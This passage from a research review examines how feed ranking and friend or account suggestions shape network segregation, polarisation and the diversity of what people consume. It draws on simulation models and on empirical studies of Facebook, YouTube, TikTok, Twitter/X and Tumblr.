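Homophily is hard to interpret because ties formed through mutual friends can amplify the apparent preference for one's own group. Asikainen and colleagues fitted their model to existing networks, including Facebook friendships at 100 universities. In the largest of these, with users grouped by graduation year, amplification could account for up to about 60% of the apparent preference. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that every tie formed through a mutual friend. It also covers all ties, whether or not a platform suggested them.

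Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, dispute the idea that friend-of-friend ties make segregation worse. They measure integration as the share of ties that cross between groups. They prove that, in large networks where ties form independently, connecting a random pair of friends of friends raises this share if and only if the network is homophilous. In such a network, similar people connect readily, so a friend of a friend who is still a stranger is often from another group. But a tie between two random strangers would raise integration more. In the example, 33% of existing ties cross between the groups, compared with 44% of friend-of-friend suggestions and 50% of random ones.

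Abebe and colleagues object that the earlier model applies users' preference for their own group to friends of friends as well as to strangers. When they let users accept friends of friends regardless of group, but kept the preference for other new ties, a larger role for friends of friends made the network more integrated. Both calculations are right under their assumptions about behaviour. Which one applies depends on whether a mutual friend makes people less choosy.

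### Mutual friends and opposed camps

In these models the groups never change, so they cover only half of the loop. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, let opinions change along with ties. Their simulated platform knows nothing about opinions and favours strangers who share many friends with the user. A later model by Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, includes this rule as a special case. The chance that the platform suggests a particular stranger is roughly proportional to

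(number of mutual friends)^η

with a little noise, so that people with no mutual friends have some chance too. The user always accepts and drops one existing tie at random, because attention is limited.

The exponent η strongly affects how many suggestions fall within the group. In the two-group example, a runner has on average five mutual friends with another runner for every four with a cyclist. If every stranger had exactly these numbers, η = 1 would give the 56% calculated above. With η = 3, 66% of suggestions would be within the group, which is about enough to maintain the existing share. With η = 10, it would be 90%. A platform that lists the person with the most mutual friends first is in effect using a high η, and its suggestions can segregate a network that random friend-of-friend suggestions would integrate.

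In the version by Dantas Franco and colleagues, each round of tie changes is followed by a change of opinion:

next opinion = 0.99 × current opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × friend's opinion)

The average runs over the user's friends. Without their influence, an opinion shrinks towards zero by 1% per step. Friends pull it towards their side, and the tanh function limits the influence of friends with extreme opinions. Opinions end up between −10 and 10.

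If everyone is connected and ties are fixed or change at random, the whole population settles on the same extreme opinion, at about 9.95 or about −9.95. The researchers count this as consensus, and it scores zero for polarisation because they measure polarisation by the spread of opinions.

Suppose all the runners hold one opinion and all the cyclists hold the opposite. Under the formula, this split lasts only if more than about 73% of ties are within groups. Below that, the slightest imbalance eventually tips everyone to one side. Ruth's network, at 67%, would not sustain the split. At 79%, the share produced by friends of friends and a three-to-one preference, the two groups' opinions would stay at about 5.3 and −5.3. So a modest change in who connects with whom can determine whether a disagreement lasts, even if people respond to their friends as before.

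Santos and colleagues found something similar in their simulations. Favouring strangers with many mutual friends created tight-knit communities in which opposed opinions could persist. They call these "inadvertent echo chambers", since nobody in the model is trying to avoid disagreement. In a summary published by the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study, they say that current platforms probably make suggestions of this kind. Meta lists mutual friends among the inputs to its suggestions, though a real system combines many inputs and its users reject many of the suggestions.

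Dantas Franco and colleagues compared friend suggestions based on mutual friends with suggestions based on similar opinions. Either could polarise the population once the platform relied on it strongly enough. Opinion similarity did so at a weaker reliance, with an exponent of around 1, and produced the widest spread of opinions. Mutual friends required an exponent above 1. They also broke the network into more pieces, with the population as a whole leaning to one side. When suggestions relied heavily on similar opinions, giving mutual friends a small weight kept the network connected and allowed moderate opinions to survive. A mutual friend can link a user to someone who disagrees, whom a search for similar opinions would never find.

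### The opinion rule and the starting network

Models with other opinion rules have given similar results, which is some evidence that the findings don't depend on one formula. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021) uses opinions anchored to a starting point, much like those in the model by Rossi and colleagues. High polarisation arose when friend-of-friend suggestions were combined with a preference for connecting with people who agree. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) uses a voter model, in which opinions are discrete and spread by copying. It compares users who can connect with anyone who shares their opinion with users who can find new contacts only among friends of friends. The friend-of-friend restriction increased polarisation and broke the network into many small pieces, whereas the network typically splits into two when users can connect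 with anyone who shares their opinion.

In a less reassuring comparison, reviewed in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalisation polarises people depends largely on the opinion rule. In the formula above, a friend from the other camp always pulls the user towards that camp, so cross-group ties moderate opinions by assumption. Under a bounded-confidence rule, people ignore any opinion too far from their own, so the same tie would have no effect. Some people may even react against opposing views. Santos and colleagues tested a mixed population, in which contact with the other side drew some users closer and pushed others away, and found that connecting people who had few friends in common still moderated opinions overall.

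The effect of friend recommenders also depends on the starting network. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2022) tested several recommenders on artificial networks with adjustable levels of homophily and community division. The recommenders significantly strengthened echo chambers only where the network was already considerably homophilous. Where echo chambers had fully formed, the recommenders made almost no further difference. Both findings held under two very different rules for how opinions change. If real networks behave this way, a platform's suggestions would matter most in partly sorted communities, and a study of a thoroughly divided community could find no effect because the damage had already occurred.

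The pattern of ties between users also changes the effect of content ranking. In *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, Perra and Rocha (2019) simulated filtered feeds on several kinds of network. Echo chambers formed more easily where contacts were clustered, even when the two opinions began with equal support. Compact blocs of opinion did not form easily where contacts were unclustered, especially if a few users had far more contacts than the rest. The same ranking software could therefore have different effects on a network of close-knit friends and on one where most people follow a few celebrities.

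### After the suggestions stop

A suggested tie can lead to further ties that no platform suggested. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, simulated this in a network that began with two groups of 50 users and gained five newcomers at each step. Newcomers first met strangers, connecting more readily with similar ones, and then met some of their new friends' friends. From step 50, the platform also suggested ties to all users, who accepted half of them. The suggestions ended at step 100, 200 or 400, depending on the run. The researchers compared each run with the same kind of network grown without suggestions.

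Suggesting random friends of friends lowered homophily, as expected from the two-group sum, and suggesting similar people raised it. After the suggestions stopped, homophily slowly moved back towards its natural level.

The delay comes partly from indirect ties. Suppose the platform introduces Ana to Ben, and Fay later joins, befriends Ben, and meets Ana through him. The platform didn't suggest Fay's tie with Ana, but that tie would not exist without the earlier suggestion. Among the ties that newcomers made through friends, the proportion that depended on a past suggestion stayed constant after the suggestions had ended. These ties crossed between groups less often than other ties newcomers made through friends if the platform had been suggesting similar people, and more often if it had been suggesting friends of friends. When Zhang and colleagues prevented newcomers from meeting people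 through suggested ties, homophily returned to its natural level faster.

Friend-of-friend suggestions at first made the number of connections per user more equal. After the suggestions stopped, inequality rose well above its natural level, because established users kept the ties they had gained and newcomers had no such help. This reversal depends on users keeping all their old ties. In a version of the model where each accepted suggestion replaced an existing tie, the effect faded instead of reversing.

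The group structure can also change the result. In one version, a minority of 40% preferred its own members, while the majority had more ties with the minority than with one another. Friend-of-friend suggestions then made the minority less homophilous and the majority more so. Most of a majority user's friends were in the minority, and the new people suggested through those friends were often other majority users.

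On this simulated platform, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made friend-of-friend suggestions appear to affect clustering about twice as much as they did, because clustering was changing anyway. For suggestions of similar people, the comparison would have shown clustering falling, although the suggestions raised it. Tastes are fixed in the model, so these lasting effects don't require anyone's interests to change. If new friends also changed what people like, the effects could last longer.

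### Segregation before polarization

When ties and opinions both change, one may change well before the other. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users who each follow about 15 accounts and also see ten recommended posts at a time. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Users ignore any post that differs from their own opinion by 0.45 or more and move part of the way towards the average of the rest. Occasionally, a user unfollows somebody they disagree with and follows the author of a recommended post they agree with. The recommender therefore changes the network even though it only selects posts.

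Whether opinions or the network splits first depends largely on how fast users change their minds compared with how fast they change whom they follow. In one pair of runs with random recommendations, users had the same 2.5% chance at each step of replacing an account they disagreed with. When users moved 5% of the way towards the posts they agreed with, opinions split into camps before the network did. When they moved 0.5% of the way, the network split first, because users had replaced most of the accounts they disagreed with before their own opinions had moved far.

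Zhao and colleagues then compared a recommender that selects posts with opinions closest to the user's against one that selects posts by people who share the most connections with the user. They tried 1,024 combinations of settings and ran each 36 times. Where opinions and ties changed at similar rates, recommending the closest opinions made segregation more likely to come first. In some settings where opinions changed much faster than ties, it made this less likely.

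Networks that segregated first nearly always reached a consensus in the end when users could not repost, but a significant proportion ended up polarised when they could. Reposts carry opinions beyond an author's own followers, and early on they connected distant users. But a repost can also offend a follower who agrees with the person reposting it. In networks that segregated first, reposting led users to unfollow and replace accounts 34% more often, and it helped keep clusters of users at separate opinions.

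The recommender that matched opinions also made these events happen earlier, by about a third of the length of the whole process. In networks that segregated first, it produced 7% more closed triangles of accounts than the recommender based on shared connections, even though that recommender directly proposes people who would complete a triangle. Matching content can therefore build a tight-knit network without any information about who knows whom. However, in populations that were heading for consensus anyway, the opinion-matching recommender tended to help them avoid a phase of high polarisation on the way.

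These results all use a cut-off of 0.45. The researchers chose it because the model tends to produce two camps at around 0.4, and they wanted some cases of consensus as well. Other cut-offs give different numbers of camps, so the simulations cannot show how often real populations would split. They do suggest that if researchers surveyed opinions after users had sorted themselves but before their views had moved, they would find little change and might wrongly conclude that the recommender had no effect.

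### One person's range and everyone's range

Recommenders may also make people more alike, even as polarisation moves groups further apart. Both can happen at once if people within each group come to watch the same things.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates users with fixed tastes. The recommender learns from users' choices, which depend partly on what it has already recommended, so each retraining treats its earlier influence as evidence of taste. Users' choices became more alike than their tastes justified, and the recommendations served them no better. This is the shorter loop, in which the user doesn't change, spread across a population, because one person's clicks affect what the system shows to similar people.

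How similar people's interests are is a separate matter from how broad each person's interests are. Suppose Ruth watches videos about running and cooking, Amir watches chess and gardening, and Lena watches football and film. A recommender that promotes whatever is popular might lead all three to watch cooking, football and film. Each person's range would have widened from two topics to three, while the group's would have shrunk from six to three. If the recommender then learned each person's favourite topic and showed nothing else, Ruth might watch only cooking, Amir only film and Lena only football. Each person's range would have narrowed to one topic, and they would have no topics in common.

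Researchers call the first pattern, wider individual choice with narrower collective choice, the diversity paradox. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* tested it in simulations that started from real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Each run used one of eight recommenders, retrained monthly over two simulated years. The researchers varied the adoption rate (the share of choices users made from the recommended list) from 0 to 100%. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when concentrated on a few.

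At the end of the two years, the Amazon runs mostly fitted the paradox. Higher adoption spread each shopper's purchases slightly more evenly across items under most recommenders, but concentrated total sales on fewer items. With the recommender SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. As adoption rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Under three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases more than doubled.

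The music runs gave different results. Individual listening became much more evenly spread as adoption rose, but collective concentration changed little, and the overlap between listeners grew by 15% at most. Last.fm users had over 9,000 artists to choose from, against about 1,400 items in the Amazon data, so their histories had less in common from the start. One recommender, ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, sent more listeners to obscure music and increased both individual and collective diversity at full adoption. The paradox therefore depends on the catalogue, the recommender and how often people follow recommendations.

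The individual measure is also limited because it only captures how evenly a person consumes the items they have already tried. A listener who splits their plays equally between two artists gets a perfect score, while one who plays fifty artists but has a favourite scores lower. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, individual scores improved largely because listeners spread their attention more evenly over music they already played, without discovering much new music.

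Individual diversity fell over time in every run, whatever the adoption rate. It fell along a similar path even with zero adoption, when users never chose from the recommended list. The rule for unaided choices is therefore a likelier cause than the feedback loop, which *The Diversity Paradox revisited* blames for the decline. In the paper's account, recommendations may broaden a person's choices at first, but the loop then steadily narrows them. The rule for unaided choices draws 40% of the options from items the user has chosen most often before and another 40% from items popular with everyone, so simulated users will repeat themselves even if the recommender has no influence on them.

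## Records of what real users were shown and chose

Simulated users follow whatever rule a modeller gives them, so researchers need other evidence about real users. Much of that evidence comes from records. A platform's logs show which posts were available to each user, which appeared on screen and which the user clicked, but outside researchers can seldom obtain these logs. Browser records come from volunteers who install software that records the pages they visit. These records cover many websites, and researchers can combine them with surveys, as *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* does for political news in Europe and the United States. Some platforms also let users download their activity history, which they can donate to researchers.

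Such records can show that a feed narrowed or that a person watched more of something, but they are much worse at showing why. The system chose Ruth's running videos based on what she had watched before, and she could only choose which to finish from what it offered. Asking her about her views doesn't fully solve the problem. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that observational studies often confuse the persuasive power of content with the habits of people who already agreed with it.

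### Narrowing tastes on MovieLens

One way around the problem is to compare people who follow a recommender with people who ignore it. *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), by Tien Nguyen and co-authors, did this on MovieLens, a site that recommends films from users' ratings. Nguyen (2014) explained the method in a blog post. The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn the newcomer's tastes, and ratings from the next three months, when people may be rating films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films were. Users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks formed the "following" group, and users who never took any formed the "ignoring" group.

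As users rated more films, MovieLens recommended a narrower range to them, and the films they rated became more alike. The range narrowed less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them. Nguyen concluded that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences and that recommendations can counteract it. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* later reproduced the pattern in a simulation, where recommendations also produced the diversity paradox.

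Users sorted themselves into the two groups, which weakens the comparison. People who try a site's suggestions may already be more adventurous, and their range might have held up as well without the suggestions. The study recorded what users engaged with and what the system then showed them, but ratings are its only measure of interest. Someone whose ratings narrow may have developed narrower tastes, or may have become better at finding the films they always liked.

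### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) used Facebook's logs to track which news links users' friends shared, which appeared on users' screens, and which users clicked. It covered 10.1 million US users who gave their political affiliation on their profiles, and 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs. The researchers scored each link by the average affiliation of the people who shared it. Over six months, these users' friends shared the links 3.8 billion times, 903 million of those shares appeared on users' screens, and users clicked 59 million times.

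The researchers called a story "cross-cutting" if it aligned with the other political side. Their summary, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), gives the share of cross-cutting stories at each stage.

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

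For liberals, friends had by far the largest effect, halving the share of stories from the opposing side. Ranking lowered that share by about one percentage point for both liberals and conservatives. Among users whose friends had shared at least one story from each side, 96% saw a story from the opposing side and 54% clicked on one.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited Facebook users' exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. If clicking is the only choice counted, this is true only of conservatives. Ranking made them 5% less likely to see a story a friend had shared if it opposed their views than if it supported them, and they were 17% less likely to click on an opposing story once they saw it. For liberals, the figures were 8% for ranking and 6% for clicking, so ranking had a slightly larger effect. The general conclusion depends on counting the choice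 of friends as an individual choice, although Facebook also suggests friends.

The stages are also less separate than they look in the table. Facebook ranked stories partly by how often a user had clicked on links to the same websites, so part of the effect attributed to ranking came from earlier clicks. Ranking in turn affected clicks by determining each story's place in the feed. The researchers adjusted for position when they estimated the effect of choice, but could not remove the user's history from the ranking.

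The sample was limited to the 9% of US users who stated a political affiliation, and they may read news differently from other users. All three researchers worked for Facebook, which they said placed no restrictions on the study's design or publication. The logs cover what users saw and what they did next, but the researchers treated each person's politics as fixed, so the study provides no evidence on whether the feed changed anyone's mind.

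### Ideological segregation in 2020

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using aggregated data on 208 million US users during the 2020 election. They compared the political news that users could have seen with what they saw and what they engaged with, and found that ideological segregation was high and rose at each step. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and this part contained most of the misinformation. According to AllSides (2023), 97% of the political news pages that Meta's fact-checkers rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers. This is a share of pages, so it doesn't mean that conservatives made up 97% of the viewers.

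The study measured segregation with an index based on the conservative share of each outlet's audience. The index is the average of this share over everything conservatives see, minus its average over everything liberals see. It ranges from 0, if both sides see the same outlets in the same proportions, to 1, if they have no outlets in common.

The result depends on whether "outlet" means a website or a single story. Suppose conservatives see one story from a conservative news site and one conservative clip from a video site, while liberals see one story from a liberal news site and one liberal clip from the same video site. No story has a mixed audience, so the index by story is 1. But half of the video site's audience is conservative. The websites conservatives visit therefore have audiences that are on average 75% conservative, compared with 25% for the websites liberals visit, so the index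 by website is 0.5.

If the ranking then shows half as many clips from the video site because they load slowly, the averages become 83% and 17%. The index by website rises to 0.67, while the index by story stays at 1. Measured by website, ranking appears to have increased segregation, even though nobody sees anything more one-sided than before.

Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, argued that something like this had happened in the 2020 data. Segregation rose after ranking when González-Bailón and colleagues grouped links by website, but not overall when they analysed each link separately. Messing considers the separate links the better measure, while González-Bailón and colleagues warn that grouping by website understates segregation. In response to a draft from Messing, González-Bailón pointed out that ranking slightly increased segregation in links posted by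 users and Pages but reduced it in links posted in groups, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Messing has a stake as a former Facebook researcher and a co-author of the 2015 study, but the objection rests on González-Bailón's own figures. It refutes the claim that ranking made segregation worse, at least on average across all users, but not the findings of high segregation and the conservative corner of the news. Most of the segregation was already present in what friends, Pages and groups had posted, before any ranking. Like the earlier study, this one compares what the feed could have shown with what it did show and what users then did. It did not measure whether their interests or opinions changed.

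### How viewers reach extreme YouTube channels

Most of the concern about YouTube is about rabbit holes, so how viewers reach extreme videos matters as much as whether they watch them. According to the review by Liu and colleagues, Hosseinmardi and co-authors (2021) tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that views often came from links on other websites rather than from YouTube recommendations. People's consumption of radical videos was related to their preferences both on YouTube and elsewhere online, which suggests that many viewers were already interested in such content.

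Chen and co-authors (2023) combined browser records from a national sample with survey answers. Few people watched alternative or extreme channels, and those who did tended to subscribe to them already. Watching was associated with hostile sexism, but the data don't show whether the attitudes or the viewing came first.

A subscription or an outside link is evidence of choice at the moment of viewing, but earlier recommendations may have influenced that choice. A viewer might have discovered a channel through a recommendation two years earlier, subscribed, and never needed another recommendation to find it. Liu and colleagues note that Chen's results don't rule out that recommendations first exposed people to the channels they subscribe to. A link on another site might also come from a feed that another recommender had ranked. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, and records collected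 after that can't establish how the earlier version behaved.

An earlier study by Ribeiro and co-authors came closer to observing movement over time by following almost 6 million commenters across 349 channels. It found that people who commented on milder channels outside the mainstream were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. YouTube recommended alt-right channels from these milder channels, but the researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the alt-right. These findings are consistent with the milder channels acting as a gateway to extremism. But people who were already becoming more extreme could show the same pattern of comments, and commenters are an unusually active minority of viewers.

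Brown and co-authors (2022) had participants log in to their own YouTube accounts, open an assigned video and follow instructions about which recommendation to click, such as always the first, for more than 20 steps. Because participants couldn't pick what they liked, differences in where they ended up reflected the data YouTube had on their accounts. The slant of the recommended videos was modestly correlated with participants' own ideology, but recommendations leaned towards the centre-right for participants of all political views. The study therefore found some personalisation, but it did not measure how often people would follow such a path if left alone, or how watching the videos would affect them.

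### What a TikTok history reveals

TikTok's For You page plays one video at a time and the user's history records each one, but it is difficult to tell which videos TikTok showed because of past behaviour. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) arrange a user's recommendations in order and separate those that exploit the user's known interests from those that explore beyond them. They then examine how viewing time, likes and follows affect the personalisation.

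Simply counting the videos that resemble a user's past favourites would overstate how much TikTok personalises the feed. Suppose 40% of the videos in Ruth's history resemble something she has already watched to the end or liked. If 25% of a random feed would too, because cooking and comedy are popular with everybody, only the remaining 15 percentage points suggest personalisation. Vombatkere and colleagues therefore compared real histories with a randomised baseline and with feeds from automated accounts. This lets researchers estimate how strongly engagement affects what TikTok shows, which is the first link in the loop, but not whether the videos then changed the user's interests.

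Donated histories also have gaps. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) collected 100 of them, paying each donor an extra $15. Watch time has to be calculated from when the next video starts, so it is unknown for the last video in a session. A user who puts the phone down in the middle of a video could seem very interested in it. The researchers could retrieve details for only about 70% of the videos in a typical history. If TikTok had removed many of the missing videos for breaking its rules, the feed would look tamer in the history than it had been.

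The researchers reasonably expect people to watch more of a video that interests them. But rising watch time is as ambiguous as Ruth's growing count of running videos. To resolve the ambiguity, researchers need information about what users want that doesn't come from their engagement.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, without first seeing them in their feeds.

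The researchers expressed differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings varied among the chronological tweets. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD) than the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After ranked tweets, readers felt worse about the other political side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own.

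Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they preferred the ranked tweets very slightly, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted to see.

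Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Ranking tweets by what people say they want could therefore narrow a political feed more than ranking by engagement does. However, participants chose from only about 20 tweets each, half of which came from the engagement ranking. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed.

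Milli's study is unusual because it came close to observing how a feed affects what people think. But it measured feelings immediately after each tweet, and brief irritation may have no lasting effect. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. The recommender influenced even the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that ranking has already shown them.

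*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares users' feeds with their values, which are more durable than reactions to tweets. In September and October 2024, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities recruited 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model identified which of these values each post expressed. The researchers could then examine which posts from followed accounts the ranking promoted and whether those posts expressed the users' values.

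The study used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the values in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30, but the ranking's promotion of those posts did not.

| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
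| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study again found a negative figure for Democrats, −0.20, but a slightly positive one for Republicans, 0.04.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People sometimes reply to a post because they object to it, and Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27, a post with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.10, while a post with a 1% chance of each scores 0.28. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, X may learn to show them more such posts, which would provoke more replies. In this feedback loop, the feed would move away from the user's values even though those values hadn't changed.

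The evidence for that loop is thin. Only 149 participants supplied usable records of their likes, reposts and replies, 961 in all. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 of these records if the same share applies to them. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The comparison also appears to use one set of promoted values for many users at once. If so, the negative figures could have a simpler explanation, which is that the ranking promoted certain values to everybody without learning from individual users' replies.

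The likes and reposts in the study suggest that users engage more with content they find palatable than with content they disagree with. Only the Democrats' replies suggest the opposite, and only weakly. Yet Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, summarised the study as showing that users engage more with content they disagree with. X may have changed since the study. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the platform had cut its recommendations of outrage-provoking posts by an order of magnitude after the results came out.

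*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which participants used controls to weight the values they wanted in their feeds. The resulting feeds matched their personal values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Like Epstein's survey, the experiments show a gap between what people endorse and what a platform infers from their behaviour. Neither study followed people long enough to find out whether using the engagement-ranked feed would change what they endorse.

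## Records of friend, account and group suggestions

Platforms record when each follow or friendship began, so researchers can compare a network before and after the platform started suggesting connections. In simulated networks, suggesting friends of friends produced more closed circles of acquaintances, and researchers can use the dates to check whether the same happened among real users.

### Twitter starts suggesting accounts

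On 30 July 2010 Twitter launched "Who to Follow", a box beside the timeline that showed three accounts at a time, and extended it to all users within about a week. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) treated the launch as a natural experiment, an event whose timing lets researchers estimate cause and effect without assigning people to groups.

Su and colleagues counted all new follows, from any source, in the four weeks before the rollout and the four weeks after it. Clicks on the box would have been an inaccurate measure of its effect, because some users who clicked would have followed the account anyway, and others saw a suggestion, didn't click, and followed the account later. The daily average of new follows rose by about 22%. Twitter released no other major product at the time, and the rise remained after the researchers allowed for growth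 in the number of users and for the day of the week.

| New follows on Twitter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
| Share going to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer | 75% | 71% |
| Share eventually followed back | 38% | 36% |
| Share closing at least one triangle | 72% | 75% |
| Median number of triangles closed | 5 | 7 |

A follow closes a triangle when it connects a user to someone already linked to one of their contacts. The models predict the rise in triangles, but the rise is modest, partly because most follows already closed a triangle before Twitter began suggesting accounts. The counts exclude follows that users had undone by August 2011, when Twitter took the network snapshot the researchers used.

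Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before. The rate rose by roughly 15% for accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers and by about 50% for those with 100,000 or more. Sociologists use the term cumulative advantage for this pattern, in which those who already have the most gain the most. Su and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier test on SocialBlue, a social network at IBM. Researchers there divided users into groups of about 600 and gave each group a different recommender. The one that suggested friends of friends brought disproportionate gains to popular users.

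### Why popular accounts gained most

The obvious explanation is that Twitter suggested celebrities too often, but it turns out to be wrong. In simplified form, a friend-of-friend recommender picks a random account that Ruth follows, and then a random account which that one follows. Su and colleagues prove that in a network wired at random,

P(suggesting an account) ≈ the account's followers / all follows in the network

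The second pick is equally likely to land on any follow in the network, so an account with ten times the followers is ten times as likely to be picked. Suggestions in proportion to followers would raise every account's follower count by the same percentage, giving popular accounts no relative advantage. Twitter's records from October 2015 roughly fit the formula. Suggestions per follower varied by no more than a factor of two between the smallest accounts and the largest, with the largest receiving somewhat fewer per follower.

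The advantage arises because popular accounts grow slowly without suggestions. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. If suggestions added 0.05% a day to both, the larger account's growth rate would rise by half, from 0.1% to 0.15%, and the smaller account's by a sixth, from 0.3% to 0.35%. Popular accounts may grow slowly partly because their followers largely share the same followers. An account with a million followers typically had about 10 million followers of followers, or ten per follower, while an account with a thousand followers had about a million, or a thousand per follower.

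Users also accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion. They may have recognised the names, or the suggestions may have been better because Twitter had more data on those accounts. How much each cause contributed is uncertain. The 0.05% in the calculation is illustrative, so its close match with the real gains doesn't prove that slow natural growth explains everything. The acceptance rates date from 2015 because Twitter no longer had the records from the launch.

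The effect of cumulative advantage on division between groups is also unclear. Runners and cyclists have more in common than before if they all follow the same few stars, but they may have less if each group has its own stars. Su and colleagues did not examine what the followed accounts posted, and they left the effect on the variety of information to later work.

### Recommended and spontaneous contacts on Tumblr

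In *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, Aiello and Barbieri (2017) used a log of the suggestions each user saw on the blogging platform Tumblr to identify which follows made from January 2015 on came from a suggestion. A before-and-after comparison can't do this. They counted a follow as recommended if it came shortly after the suggestion appeared on screen. Some of those users would have followed the blog anyway, so "recommended" describes the timing of a follow and doesn't establish its cause.

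Tumblr suggested four blogs at a time, chosen partly by the topics a user liked and partly by whom their contacts followed. The median recommended blog had about ten times as many followers as the median blog that users found for themselves. The median overlap between the user's contacts and the new blog's was four times as large for recommended follows as for spontaneous ones.

As a result, personal networks spread out more slowly. Aiello and Barbieri measured the average number of steps between a user's contacts, which grows when the user reaches into unfamiliar circles. A recommended contact increased this distance 5% less than a spontaneous one. Spontaneous contacts were also far more likely to have no ties to anyone the user already followed, and so to open a new circle. A typical personal network took shape within the user's first month and first 50 to 100 follows, so early suggestions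 could have a lasting influence.

In a further test, suggestions seemed to increase variety. Aiello and Barbieri formed about 25,000 groups of users who had joined Tumblr within 30 days of one another and had first followed the same blogs, up to five, in the same order. Some users in each group then took their next contact from a suggestion, and the rest found one unaided. They scored the variety of these next choices from 0, if everyone picked the same blog, to 1, if everyone picked a different one. The users who took suggestions always made more varied choices on average.

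These results are compatible because they measure different things. Suggestions kept each user's network compact but made users who started out alike differ more from one another. That is roughly the reverse of the diversity paradox, in which individuals diversify but become more like one another. The most likely reason is that Tumblr reshuffled its suggestions at every page refresh, so two similar users rarely saw the same four suggestions. A platform that always listed its highest-ranked suggestions first might well produce the opposite result.

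As in the MovieLens study, people who take suggestions may already be more adventurous, and the matching doesn't rule this out. Aiello and Barbieri also looked only at the pattern of ties, and two blogs from distant parts of the network could post about the same subject.

### Random variation on LinkedIn

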